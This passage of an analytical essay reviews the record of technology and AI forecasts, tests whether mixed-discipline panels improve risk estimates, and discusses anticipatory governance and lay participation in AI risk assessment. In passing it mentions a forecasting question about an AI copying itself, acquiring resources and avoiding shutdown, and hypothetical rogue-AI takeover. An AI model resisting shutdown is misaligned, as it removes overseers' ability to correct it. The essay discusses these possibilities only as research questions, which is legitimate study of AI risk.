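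Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, graded only technology forecasts, so their results can't show whether forecasts err more about society than about technology. They found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and that quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Some of the errors in timing could have social causes, since a laboratory may have a device ready for years before customers can afford it or regulators allow it.

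Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, deliberately left social factors out of their test. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from publications of the 1990s, including a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade them. A forecast counted as entirely true if anyone in a developed country had built the system and shown in tests that it worked, or was selling it or using it at least experimentally. Armies did not have to adopt it widely, because that depends on whether there is a war. The average score was 0.76 out of 1.

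| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | about 300, all on technology | The event came within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% further ahead |
| Mullins | 435, on six subjects | The same rule, or within the range given | about 35% |
| Albright | 100, all on technology | Judges' average of 2 or better | about 45% |
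| Kott and Perconti | 81, all on military technology | The system existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

The gap between Kott and Perconti's 76% and the 14% found by Fye and colleagues is not a reliable measure of errors about society. Kott and Perconti also gave partial credit and accepted systems that arrived early, which Fye and colleagues would have marked as failures. The two studies graded different forecasts too. Mullins used nearly the same rule as Fye and colleagues but found a success rate of 36%, rather than 14%, for forecasts more than twenty years ahead. Differences between samples are therefore large enough to obscure the effect of social factors.

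Kott and Perconti also note that they did not count technologies that arrived without being forecast. Success rates for written forecasts also don't cover dangers that no forecaster mentioned, and omission is the critics' main complaint. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* concluded that existing gradings of long-range forecasts share many limitations.

### Energy forecasts that were too high

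Individual cases can show causes of error that are not visible in the totals. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared dozens of 1970s forecasts of United States energy use in 2000 with the actual figure. That figure, about 105 exajoules, was at the very bottom of the forecast range, and almost every forecaster had considered a number that low implausible.

The forecasters had assumed that energy use would keep growing with the economy, as it had in the past. After the oil embargo of 1973 and the price shock of 1979, Americans used energy more efficiently, and energy use no longer tracked economic growth as it had before. Craig and colleagues warn forecasters not to assume "fixed laws of human behavior".

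This was partly a social error, since the forecasters underestimated how people, companies and governments would respond to high prices. It was also partly technical, because the response depended on better cars, buildings and machines. The study can't show how much of the error came from each. Either way, the forecasters overestimated the problem, whereas critics usually worry that an assessor who ignores society will underestimate the danger.

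The only forecast that came close to Americans' total energy use in 2000 was by Amory Lovins, a campaigner for energy efficiency. But he expected them to be using far more renewable energy than they were, and he thought total use would be falling by then, when it was still rising. An accurate total therefore doesn't prove that the forecaster understood the causes.

A later case separates the technical and institutional parts more clearly. California suffered a series of power cuts in 2000 and 2001. The state energy commission's forecasts of peak demand had generally been within 5% of the truth, and were usually too high, although many people blamed the commission for failing to foresee the growth in demand. An assessor who checked only these forecasts would have found nothing wrong, but almost nobody had foreseen how several other problems would combine. A dry winter reduced hydroelectric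 power, and many power stations shut down at once. Utilities had to buy electricity at market prices while their customers paid low fixed prices and had no reason to use less. Loopholes in the new rules also gave suppliers a chance to manipulate the market.

Some forecasts of the period were meant to persuade. According to Craig and colleagues, the Atomic Energy Commission published a projection in 1962 that it had designed to sell nuclear power stations. Geels and Smit describe this kind of exaggeration by promoters, and it is also a risk when AI companies and their investors predict what AI will do.

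### Grading the AI scenarios

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 looks like", a story about the next five years of AI. He later worked at OpenAI and led the team that wrote "AI 2027" (2025), a more detailed scenario. The forum post *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of the 2021 story's claims about 2022 to 2024. Going by the yearly figures, 19 were correct, 9 were ambiguous or partly correct, and 7 were wrong.

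That is a good record, but the grading was rough. The post's writer spent about an hour on it and relied mostly on intuition. The published totals also divide the claims by year, not by subject, and some claims would be hard to classify as technical or social. For example, Kokotajlo imagined that recommendation algorithms would learn to minimise the chance of a user saying something "worthy of censorship in the next 48 hours". Engineers would have to build such a system, and managers would have to decide to use it, probably in secret.

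In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own "AI 2027" forecasts for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures was roughly 65% as fast as predicted.

Another much-read forecast is "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The forum post *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for that essay, judged three of its main predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. Sorting some of the clearer claims in the three forecasts by subject gives a mixed picture:

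| Forecast | Subject | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "What 2026 looks like": AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025 | Technical | Too slow. Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022 |
| "What 2026 looks like": sweeping controls on the export of AI chips | Political | Correct. The United States introduced them in October 2022 |
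| "What 2026 looks like": AI propaganda and censorship divide the internet into ideological territories | Political | Overstated so far |
| "AI 2027": quantitative progress during 2025 | Mostly technical | Too fast |
| "Situational Awareness": models that anyone can download fall far behind | Technical and political | Wrong. By 2026 the best were about three to six months behind |
| "Situational Awareness": AI companies' revenue | Economic | Too high |

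The forecasts were wrong about both technology and society, and in both directions, but the table is too small to give success rates. The mistake about downloadable models may matter most for policy. *How did Leo do?* notes that models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen stayed close to the leaders. Aschenbrenner's argument about geopolitics relied on America keeping a long lead, so this error weakens it even if his predictions about capability hold up.

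A larger collection of predictions doesn't settle the matter either, because its headline figures don't separate technical from social predictions. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, graded 59 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2024 and counted 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses. Many of the predictions concern unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular company takeover, so a success rate of 53% is better than it sounds.

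### Forecasts that missed the technology

Some well-known forecasts erred about technology rather than society. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI could transform the economy by projecting companies' spending on training, the price of computing, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computing needed. Tom Davidson later built on this approach. A comment under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the writer Scott Alexander, who found that both forecasts were close on spending and the price of computing, but expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%.

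After five years, growth of 30% a year makes the same amount of computing nearly 4 times as productive (1.3⁵ ≈ 3.7), while growth of 200% a year makes it 243 times as productive (3⁵). Cotra had taken the lower rate mainly from a single paper about one image-recognition benchmark. Cotra's economic prediction, that investors would pay for giant data centres, was right.

Professional forecasters have made similar mistakes. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems. They predicted about 13% by mid-2022, but a Google model reached 50%. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it about 9%. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached that standard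 in July 2025.

These errors weigh against the view that technical experts understand the technology and miss only the society around it. They also affect assessments of political risk. An assessor who thinks AI won't be able to replace officials and soldiers for thirty years will see little danger of a coup by people who control such AI, even if they understand coups well.

### Lonely users and fake politicians

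Two recent comparisons show social errors in opposite directions. The first is emotional reliance on chatbots, which received little early attention compared with false information or cyberattacks. In the 2023 survey of machine learning researchers by Grace and colleagues, none of the five most worrying scenarios involved it. In 2024 and 2025, American families sued Character.AI and OpenAI, alleging that the companies' chatbots had contributed to young people's suicides. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That was about 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

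A company could easily miss a percentage that small before release. If it watched 500 typical users for a week, it would expect to find fewer than one such person. Attachment also tends to grow over months, but most tests of a model last minutes.

Technical assessors had noticed the problem but seem to have given it too little weight. In its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, OpenAI warned that users might become emotionally reliant on the model, after some testers spoke to it as if they had formed a bond. How much harm the chatbots cause is still uncertain. In a four-week trial with 981 people, researchers from MIT and OpenAI found that those who chose to use a chatbot more were lonelier, but they may have used it more because they were lonely.

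Warnings about deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images made with AI, went too far. In January 2024, at the start of a year with elections in dozens of countries, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk for the next two years. Many commentators expected deepfakes to play a large part. Some did appear, including a fake recording that same month of President Biden's voice telling Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary.

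The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan later examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in about half the cases, such as when politicians used AI to translate their speeches. They judged that people could have made most of the deceptive material cheaply without AI. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and no clear evidence that any had changed a result.

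Deepfakes may still have had small effects on voters, which are hard to measure. The warnings may also have helped prevent some of the harm. In February 2024, for example, American regulators made it illegal to use AI-generated voices in automated calls without the recipient's consent. Craig and colleagues make the same point about energy forecasts, which can fail because people act on them.

The forecasters correctly predicted that AI would soon make convincing fakes, but they overestimated how much the fakes would affect an election. Campaigners already had cheaper ways to mislead people, and voters already distrusted much of what they saw.

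## Would mixed panels make risk assessments more accurate?

A mixed panel, whose members are deliberately chosen from several disciplines or walks of life, could improve a risk assessment by identifying failure paths that engineers alone would miss, or by estimating probabilities more accurately. A panel can do one without the other. For example, a sociologist might point out that a company could cut its safety team to save money, but may know no better than an engineer how often companies do that.

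A failure path makes a panel's list if at least one member thinks of it. Suppose that each of ten engineers has a 50% chance of thinking of a given technical path and a 5% chance of thinking of a given political one. If they think independently, the chance that at least one of them names the political path is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If two of the engineers are replaced with political scientists whose chances are reversed, that rises to 1 − 0.95⁸ × 0.5², or 83%, while the chance that someone names the technical path falls only from 99.9% to 99.6%. These figures are invented, but a tenth engineer will usually add little to a list that nine others have already worked on.

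Adding political scientists to a panel of engineers does not necessarily make its average estimate more accurate. If eight engineers put a risk at 2% and two political scientists put it at 10%, the panel's average is 3.6%, but the engineers may have been right.

### When a worse estimate improves the average

A simple identity shows when it helps to add someone who disagrees. Let *t* be the true value, *s*<sub>i</sub> the estimate of each panellist and *c* the panel's average. Then

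*(c − t)² = average of (s*<sub>i</sub> *− t)² − average of (s*<sub>i</sub> *− c)²*

The panel's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the diversity of their estimates, which is the average squared distance of those estimates from their own average. This follows from writing each member's error as *(s*<sub>i</sub> *− c) + (c − t)*, squaring it, and averaging across members. The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero.

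Suppose three people estimate how many serious AI incidents a regulator will record next year, and the true number turns out to be 20:

| Panel | Estimates | Average | Members' average squared error | Diversity | Panel's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three engineers | 10, 12, 14 | 12 | 66.7 | 2.7 | 64 |
| Two engineers and an economist | 10, 12, 32 | 18 | 102.7 | 98.7 | 4 |
| Two engineers and a more alarmed economist | 10, 12, 62 | 28 | 642.7 | 578.7 | 64 |

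The economist in the second row is a worse forecaster than the engineer who left, missing by 12 instead of 6. The panel still becomes much more accurate, because the engineers all guessed too low and the economist guessed too high. In the third row, the panel is more than 200 times as diverse as the all-engineer panel, but its error is exactly the same.

In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) warns against reading the identity as advice to increase diversity. A panel can't raise its diversity and keep everything else fixed, since the same estimates determine both terms. Scott Page, the social scientist who did most to popularise the identity, once said in a lecture that a crowd can be badly wrong only if its members think alike, but the third row is a counterexample. As Romaniega acknowledges, Page was more careful in a later book, where he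 wrote that choosing the three people who differ most makes even less sense than choosing the three most accurate.

So an outsider helps most when the insiders share an error and the outsider errs in the other direction. Critics of technical assessment believe that engineers all underrate social drivers. If they are right, even a mediocre political scientist could improve the average. But if some engineers overrate social drivers and others underrate them, adding a few more engineers would help about as much. We can't determine from the identity which is the case.

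### Does diversity trump ability?

People who argue for mixed panels often cite a stronger claim. In a computer experiment that Hong and Page described in their 2004 paper *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, teams chosen at random beat teams of the best individuals. Hong and Page placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver was a search rule made of three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It tried its steps in turn, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when no step led to one. In a team, the next solver started where the last one had got stuck.

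With steps of up to 12 points, a team of the ten best solvers reached an average value of 92.6, and a team of ten random solvers reached 94.5. With steps of up to 20, the averages were 93.5 and 96.1. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved that, for some group sizes, a random group of solvers beats an equally large group of the best performers from a bigger random draw. The theorem assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best one, that wherever one solver is stuck some other can make progress, and that one solver is better on its own than any other.

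In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson replied that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. It needs the further condition that no two solutions have the same value, and it also needs unlimited identical copies of each solver. For example, if there are six solvers, one for each face of a die, a group chosen by fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six. If number 1 is the best solver, the best fifty from 10,000 rolls will all be copies of number 1, and they will get stuck wherever number 1 does. The random group wins because it contains the best solver and everyone else too, so the result doesn't help an employer decide whom to hire.

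Thompson also reproduced the computer experiment, then tested teams that were as diverse as possible under Hong and Page's measure. Every such team did worse than the median of 200 random teams. If diversity had caused the random teams' success, these more diverse teams should have done better.

The theorem does look empty after this, but the experiment still illustrates that top scorers can share blind spots. It doesn't establish how often they do outside this kind of puzzle. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated Hong and Page's models, concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. In *Ability and Diversity of Skills*, Geller and Misiurewicz (2023) built a simpler model of two-person teams and found an example in which ability mattered more for easy problems and diversity for hard ones. Studies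 of real groups have found both good and bad effects of diversity, according to *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning*.

Hong and Page assume that all solvers can see the value of a solution, so when somebody finds a better one, everybody accepts it. Listing failure paths on a risk panel is at least a little like this. An engineer who would never have thought of a captured regulator can see that it belongs on the list once a colleague mentions it. But when the panel estimates probabilities, no member can see that 10% is a better estimate than 2%. Members may also disagree about what counts as harm. Romaniega shows that Hong and Page's result can reverse once disagreement is possible, and that one mistake by one member can then be enough for a diverse group to lose to an able one.

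### Different panels, different answers

Caroline Hussler, Paul Muller and Patrick Rondé (2011) compared experts with lay people in a Delphi study on the future of nuclear energy in France, and found that their views differed. An organiser who invites only one group will therefore miss the other's views. But they could not check which group was more accurate, because the future they asked about had not yet arrived.

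Research on medical panels has the same limitation. In 1995, Ian Coulter, Alan Adams and Paul Shekelle compared two panels that had rated when spinal manipulation was an appropriate treatment for back pain. One panel mixed several professions and the other consisted entirely of chiropractors, who earn their living from the treatment. The chiropractors rated it appropriate in more cases. There is good reason to trust the mixed panel more here, since it dilutes a conflict of interest. Mixing professions might improve a panel of AI companies' staff in the same way. But that benefit would come from independence, and a panel made up only of university engineers could provide some of it.

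Few Delphi studies check their predictions years later. *Delphi method applicability in drug foresight* checked predictions that Finnish drug experts made between 2009 and 2011. The experts were better at predicting that trends such as rising drug use would continue than at predicting which kinds of drug would become popular. Despite their knowledge of the field, they expected ordinary family doctors and clinics to play a larger part in treating addiction, but the system moved towards specialists. They had disagreed about changes in the law from the start.

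### How well do social scientists forecast?

The best argument for having political scientists and sociologists help make the estimates would be that they can forecast political and social events well. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested such forecasts for about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to estimate the probability of outcomes such as a government staying in power or a country's economy growing faster, slower or at the same rate. They made tens of thousands of predictions.

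The experts beat Berkeley undergraduates but lost to simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. About 15% of the outcomes they called impossible or nearly impossible happened. They were hardly more accurate within their own specialism than outside it, and economists, political scientists, historians and journalists did about equally well. But experts who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

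Igor Grossmann and colleagues (2023) ran two tournaments with questions closer to social science. Teams of social scientists received historical data, then forecast American life satisfaction, political polarisation, racial bias and similar measures, month by month for a year. The first tournament had 86 teams, and the second, six months later, had 120. On average, their forecasts were no more accurate than those of simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public.

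Teams were more accurate when they had studied the particular subject, relied on past data and used simple models. Interdisciplinary teams were also more accurate, which is the closest thing here to direct evidence for mixed panels. However, the teams had formed themselves, and researchers who seek out colleagues from other disciplines may already be better forecasters.

Neither study compared social scientists with engineers, and their questions differ from those a risk assessor would ask. Public attitudes usually change slowly, so it is hard to forecast them more accurately than a trend line does, whereas a company's decision to release a dangerous model happens once and has no trend. A specialist in corporate scandals might be better at forecasting such a decision, but nothing in either study suggests that a degree in social science would help. A panel organiser should probably look for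 a specialist in a relevant subject, such as how regulators fail, before looking for a social scientist of any kind.

Adding social scientists may therefore lengthen the list of failure paths without making the probability estimates more accurate, and it could even make them less accurate. Tetlock asked some of his experts to imagine in detail how a country's future might unfold, including the possible break-up of Canada. They came to see each possibility as more likely, and their probabilities added up to well over 100%. The open-minded experts, who were otherwise the better forecasters, were more prone to this error. A panel that doubles its list of failure paths might likewise raise its estimate of the total danger just because it has more to picture. Checking that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes sum to 100% would catch part of this error.

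Training can help too. In an American government forecasting tournament that began in 2011, Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in teams, and with or without a short course in probability. Forecasters in teams were more accurate, and about an hour of training improved scores by roughly 10%. The same people can apparently do better with a better method, which is the main alternative to the idea that assessments need different people.

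### What happened when AI experts met superforecasters

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part between June and October 2022. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and then in teams that combined the two. They could earn cash rewards for persuading others.

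The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

Neither group was a random sample of its profession. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement much concerned with existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader pointed out in a comment on the announcement that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual. Several participants blamed the lack of agreement on the format, in which they argued in written comment threads with mostly anonymous teammates. One had often waited more than a week for a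 reply.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants may have kept disagreeing because they were looking for support for what they already believed. If they had weighed the evidence impartially, their views should have moved closer together in four months. This bias would be particularly likely on questions about 2100, because no result will come in time to show that a forecaster was wrong. Consistent with this explanation, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term.

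By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Experts did better on AI. On average, they gave a 25% probability to the results that occurred on four tests, while superforecasters gave 10%. Members of the public who answered the same questions did far worse than either group.

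This seems to conflict with Grossmann's finding that the public matched the social scientists, but Grossmann and colleagues combined the forecasts of 802 people, so many individual errors cancelled out. Combining forecasts also helped in the tournament, where the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. If these figures carry over to AI risk panels, combining several independent estimates matters much more than which profession they come from.

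These results may not carry over to risk assessments, because most of the questions were about technology or rare events, such as AI test scores, the price of green hydrogen and the use of nuclear weapons. The questions hardly tested judgement of companies or regulators. The quarter of participants who were most accurate on the 38 questions were about as worried about long-term risks, up to 2100, as the rest.

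### Eight weeks on a single disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a more intensive format, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. In April and May 2023, it brought together eleven people who were very worried about AI and eleven who were not, this time with video calls, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all specialists, referred by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by effective altruists. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

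At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Little of even this small change came from debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

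Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding didn't explain their disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They differed over how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These differences stemmed from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, while the worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived.

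The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents, 22.7 percentage points, by about 1.2 points. Much of the dispute will therefore probably continue past 2030.

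This stubbornness is only partly typical. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scientists who had worked with their opponents in this way. About 34% said someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said no one had, and 41% said it was complicated.

Lasting disagreement is a practical problem for a mixed panel that has to publish one number. If the estimates are 0.12% and 20%, the ordinary average is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which forecasters sometimes prefer for very small probabilities, is about 1.5%. The choice of formula changes the official risk by a factor of about six, and neither figure matches what anybody on the panel believes. It would be more honest to publish both estimates with the reasons for them.

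The project does offer the critics some encouragement, because one of the main disagreements between the two camps was about how well society will respond, which is a question about politics and institutions. But the participants were chosen for their views on AI and their forecasting records, not for knowledge of how governments respond to danger. People with that knowledge might have given the others something new to argue about, whether or not the estimates changed.

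### A trial of the remedy

No published trial seems to have randomly varied the disciplines on an AI risk panel. The large surveys of 2025 and 2026, including the MIT Delphi study and the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, had mixed memberships, but they did not assign people to mixed and unmixed groups and compare the results. The 2011 tournament shows that random assignment is feasible. A trial for AI risk could work like this:

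- Recruit several hundred engineers and computer scientists, and as many political scientists, economists, sociologists and lawyers. Assign them at random to panels of six.
- Make some panels entirely technical, some entirely social and some half and half. Give a further set of technical panels a one-page checklist of social drivers. If these do as well as the mixed panels, the critics need a better form and not different people.
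- Give every panel the same reading, hours and questions. Half the questions should be technical, such as an AI's score on a future test. The rest should concern institutions, such as whether a named company will weaken a published safety commitment within two years, or delay a release on safety grounds.
- Ask each person for private estimates before the discussion and again afterwards.
- Ask each panel to list the twenty most important ways in which a particular AI product could cause harm.

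The wording has to be identical because small changes to it can affect estimates more than discipline does. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds ("1 in…") instead of percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million, according to a comment under the institute's announcement. Anadon, Nemet and Verdolini (2013), in *The Future Costs of Nuclear Power Using Multiple Expert Elicitations*, noted that little was known about how a survey's design affects experts' estimates.

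Two years later, the organisers would score the probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Judges who don't know which panel wrote each list would count how many of the product's actual failures it named. The limit of twenty entries stops a panel from winning by listing everything.

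The private estimates would distinguish two possible effects of mixing. If a half-and-half panel's average is already more accurate before discussion, its members' errors cancel, as in the identity. If it improves only after discussion, they have learned from one another. Discussion could also reduce accuracy by making everybody think alike. In a computer simulation in Gomez and Lazer's *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (2019), groups with different knowledge did best in the long run when people with similar knowledge stayed together, because this kept the whole community more varied. The organisers could test this by letting engineers and social scientists deliberate separately and then averaging their answers.

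A test of mixed panels should define success in advance. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* did this by specifying a comparison with a benchmark forecast before the data came out. The benchmarks for mixed panels should include "nothing changes" and "the trend continues", since individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat either.

The trial would need about 63 panels of each kind, or nearly 380 people per kind, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two kinds of panel. Comparing four kinds would take about 1,500 people. Part of the question could be answered for much less money with individual forecasts from an existing survey, although measuring the effects of discussion would require real panels. A computer can group the forecasters into thousands of simulated panels, some all technical and some mixed,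 average each panel's estimates and score the averages as the questions resolve.

Even a clear result would apply mainly to events in the next few years. Every kind of panel might also do badly on the institutional questions. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* argues that some social outcomes, such as how a person's life turns out, stay unpredictable for deep reasons, whether people or algorithms make the predictions. If a company's behaviour under pressure is similarly unpredictable, a regulator would do better to require safeguards that work however the company behaves than to keep looking for a panel that can predict it.

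## What do public participation and scenario exercises add?

Someone who doubts that any panel can predict how a company or government will behave can still prepare for several things it might do. Anticipatory governance, a programme from science and technology studies, takes this approach. Barben, Fisher and colleagues set it out in *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (2008), a handbook chapter on engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. One of them, the political scientist David Guston, later described it in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) as "a broad-based capacity extended through society" for managing new technologies while people still can. It has three parts:

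- Foresight means working out several plausible futures, often as stories.
- Engagement means discussing a technology's goals and effects with the public, officials and businesses before the products are finished.
- Integration means that social scientists and philosophers work alongside natural scientists and engineers while the research is under way.

Supporters of this approach say they are not trying to predict the future. In *Responsibility through Anticipation*, Urueña (2022) writes that Barben and colleagues distance themselves from forecasting partly because they associate it with technological determinism. Cremer and Kemp criticised the same belief in existential risk studies. Forecasters often project how a technology will develop while assuming that politics will stay the same, and Urueña warns that this can quietly protect existing arrangements.

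In his conference slides *Anticipatory Governance*, Guston (2011) traces "anticipate" to the Latin for taking possession beforehand and relates it to "capacity". A fire drill, for example, builds capacity even if the building never burns down. By this standard, a scenario can be useful without coming true. That is reasonable, but it makes it hard to tell when an exercise has failed.

### Too early to know, too late to change

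Anticipatory governance is meant to address a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, laws and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users when OpenAI estimated how many showed signs of emotional attachment to it.

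Made-up figures show why the Collingridge dilemma is hard to escape. In a technology's first year, regulators recognise 10% of the harms it will eventually cause and could prevent 90% of those. Ten years later, they recognise 90% but could prevent only 10% of those. Either way, they prevent 9% of the harm. If they act halfway through, when they recognise 50% and could prevent half of those, they prevent 25%. Foresight is meant to help regulators recognise harms sooner, and institutions that can change course quickly would help them prevent more harm later.

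### Does speculation crowd out present problems?

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, thinks much of this effort goes into the wrong problems. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised arguments that begin with a technology that might exist one day and end with a duty to act now. An example is the argument that if medicine could stop ageing, withholding the treatment might be as bad as murder, so anyone who questions the research today is complicit in deaths. The conclusion treats a hypothetical treatment as if it already existed. Nordmann thinks ethical concern is scarce and shouldn't go to implausible futures while present developments need attention.

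The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay criticizes "if-then" reasoning for starting with the model and overlooking other causes, whereas Nordmann objects that the "if" may never come true.

Nordmann's *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* later extended the criticism to anticipatory governance itself. Fracking, or fracturing rock to extract oil and gas, was an old idea, but it surprised policymakers because they expected new science to decide the future energy mix. Nordmann also rejects the search for the best moment to intervene, because it assumes experts can steer history. Firefighters can train for an aeroplane hitting a nuclear plant without knowing anything about a future age, because aeroplanes already crash. Nordmann would still use imaginary societies, but as proposals for people to judge rather than as predictions.

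Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply this criticism to AI. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found much speculation but little about infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. This supports the claim that assessors leave out social drivers. However, Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases in September 2024 and excluded books, blogs and reports, where they acknowledge that much of the debate takes place.

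Guston, whom Nordmann quotes, replies that an "ethical ostrich" who looks only at the present may help to perpetuate "present injustices". Urueña adds that Nordmann is attacking the idea that anticipation means knowing what will come, whereas most people in the field want to explore alternatives and examine who is promoting which vision. A remote danger may also deserve attention if it is bad enough.

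In three survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether attention to distant AI risks crowds out concern about present ones. Among more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, those who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and false information. This is good evidence about public concern, but weaker evidence about how researchers and ministers divide their time, which is more strictly limited.

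Nordmann's argument also counts against some of the critics' own concerns. A coup by people with obedient AI armies is hypothetical, just as a takeover by rogue AI is. Competition between AI companies is already happening and has many precedents, so an assessor who accepted Nordmann's argument would study competition first.

### What lay people put on the list

Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Particip-AI*, asked 295 Americans to work out the benefits and harms of AI for themselves. They recruited from an online platform, in ten groups defined by ethnicity and age. Participants took about 25 minutes to go through four steps:

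1. They read about "Tech-X", which resembles ChatGPT, and "Tech-X 10", an expert-level successor five to ten years away. They listed tasks for each and chose the one task that they thought AI would change most.
2. They described the benefits of using AI for that task, the harm if it failed and the harm if somebody misused it. They also said who would be most affected and how badly.
3. They described the good and bad effects of never developing AI for the task.
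4. They decided whether anyone should develop it.

Three of the researchers sorted about a quarter of the answers into categories, and GPT-4 sorted the rest, with moderate to substantial agreement between the model and the humans. The participants raised harms that complemented experts' lists, including distrust of AI and of institutions, and they saw a need for rules to protect mental health. Their final decisions followed their views on *not* developing the technology more closely than their views on developing it. A risk assessment that lists only a system's harms would miss their views on not developing it.

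Distrust of institutions is a notable answer because no question in the questionnaire clearly invited it. The questions covered effects on individuals, as well as failure and misuse, the two categories that Zwetsloot and Dafoe found too narrow. A question about who controls the technology might have produced more such answers from lay people or engineers.

The participants found gaps in particular lists of AI risks, which is useful, but experts had already thought of at least some of these harms. Political scientists have written about distrust of institutions for decades, and one of them could probably have found some of the same gaps quickly. The participants' concern about mental health looks stronger in hindsight, since the paper appeared several months before the first American lawsuit over a chatbot and a young person's suicide. But we can't estimate from one match how often such concerns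 prove right, because nobody has counted the harms that participants imagined and that didn't happen.

### Stories instead of lists

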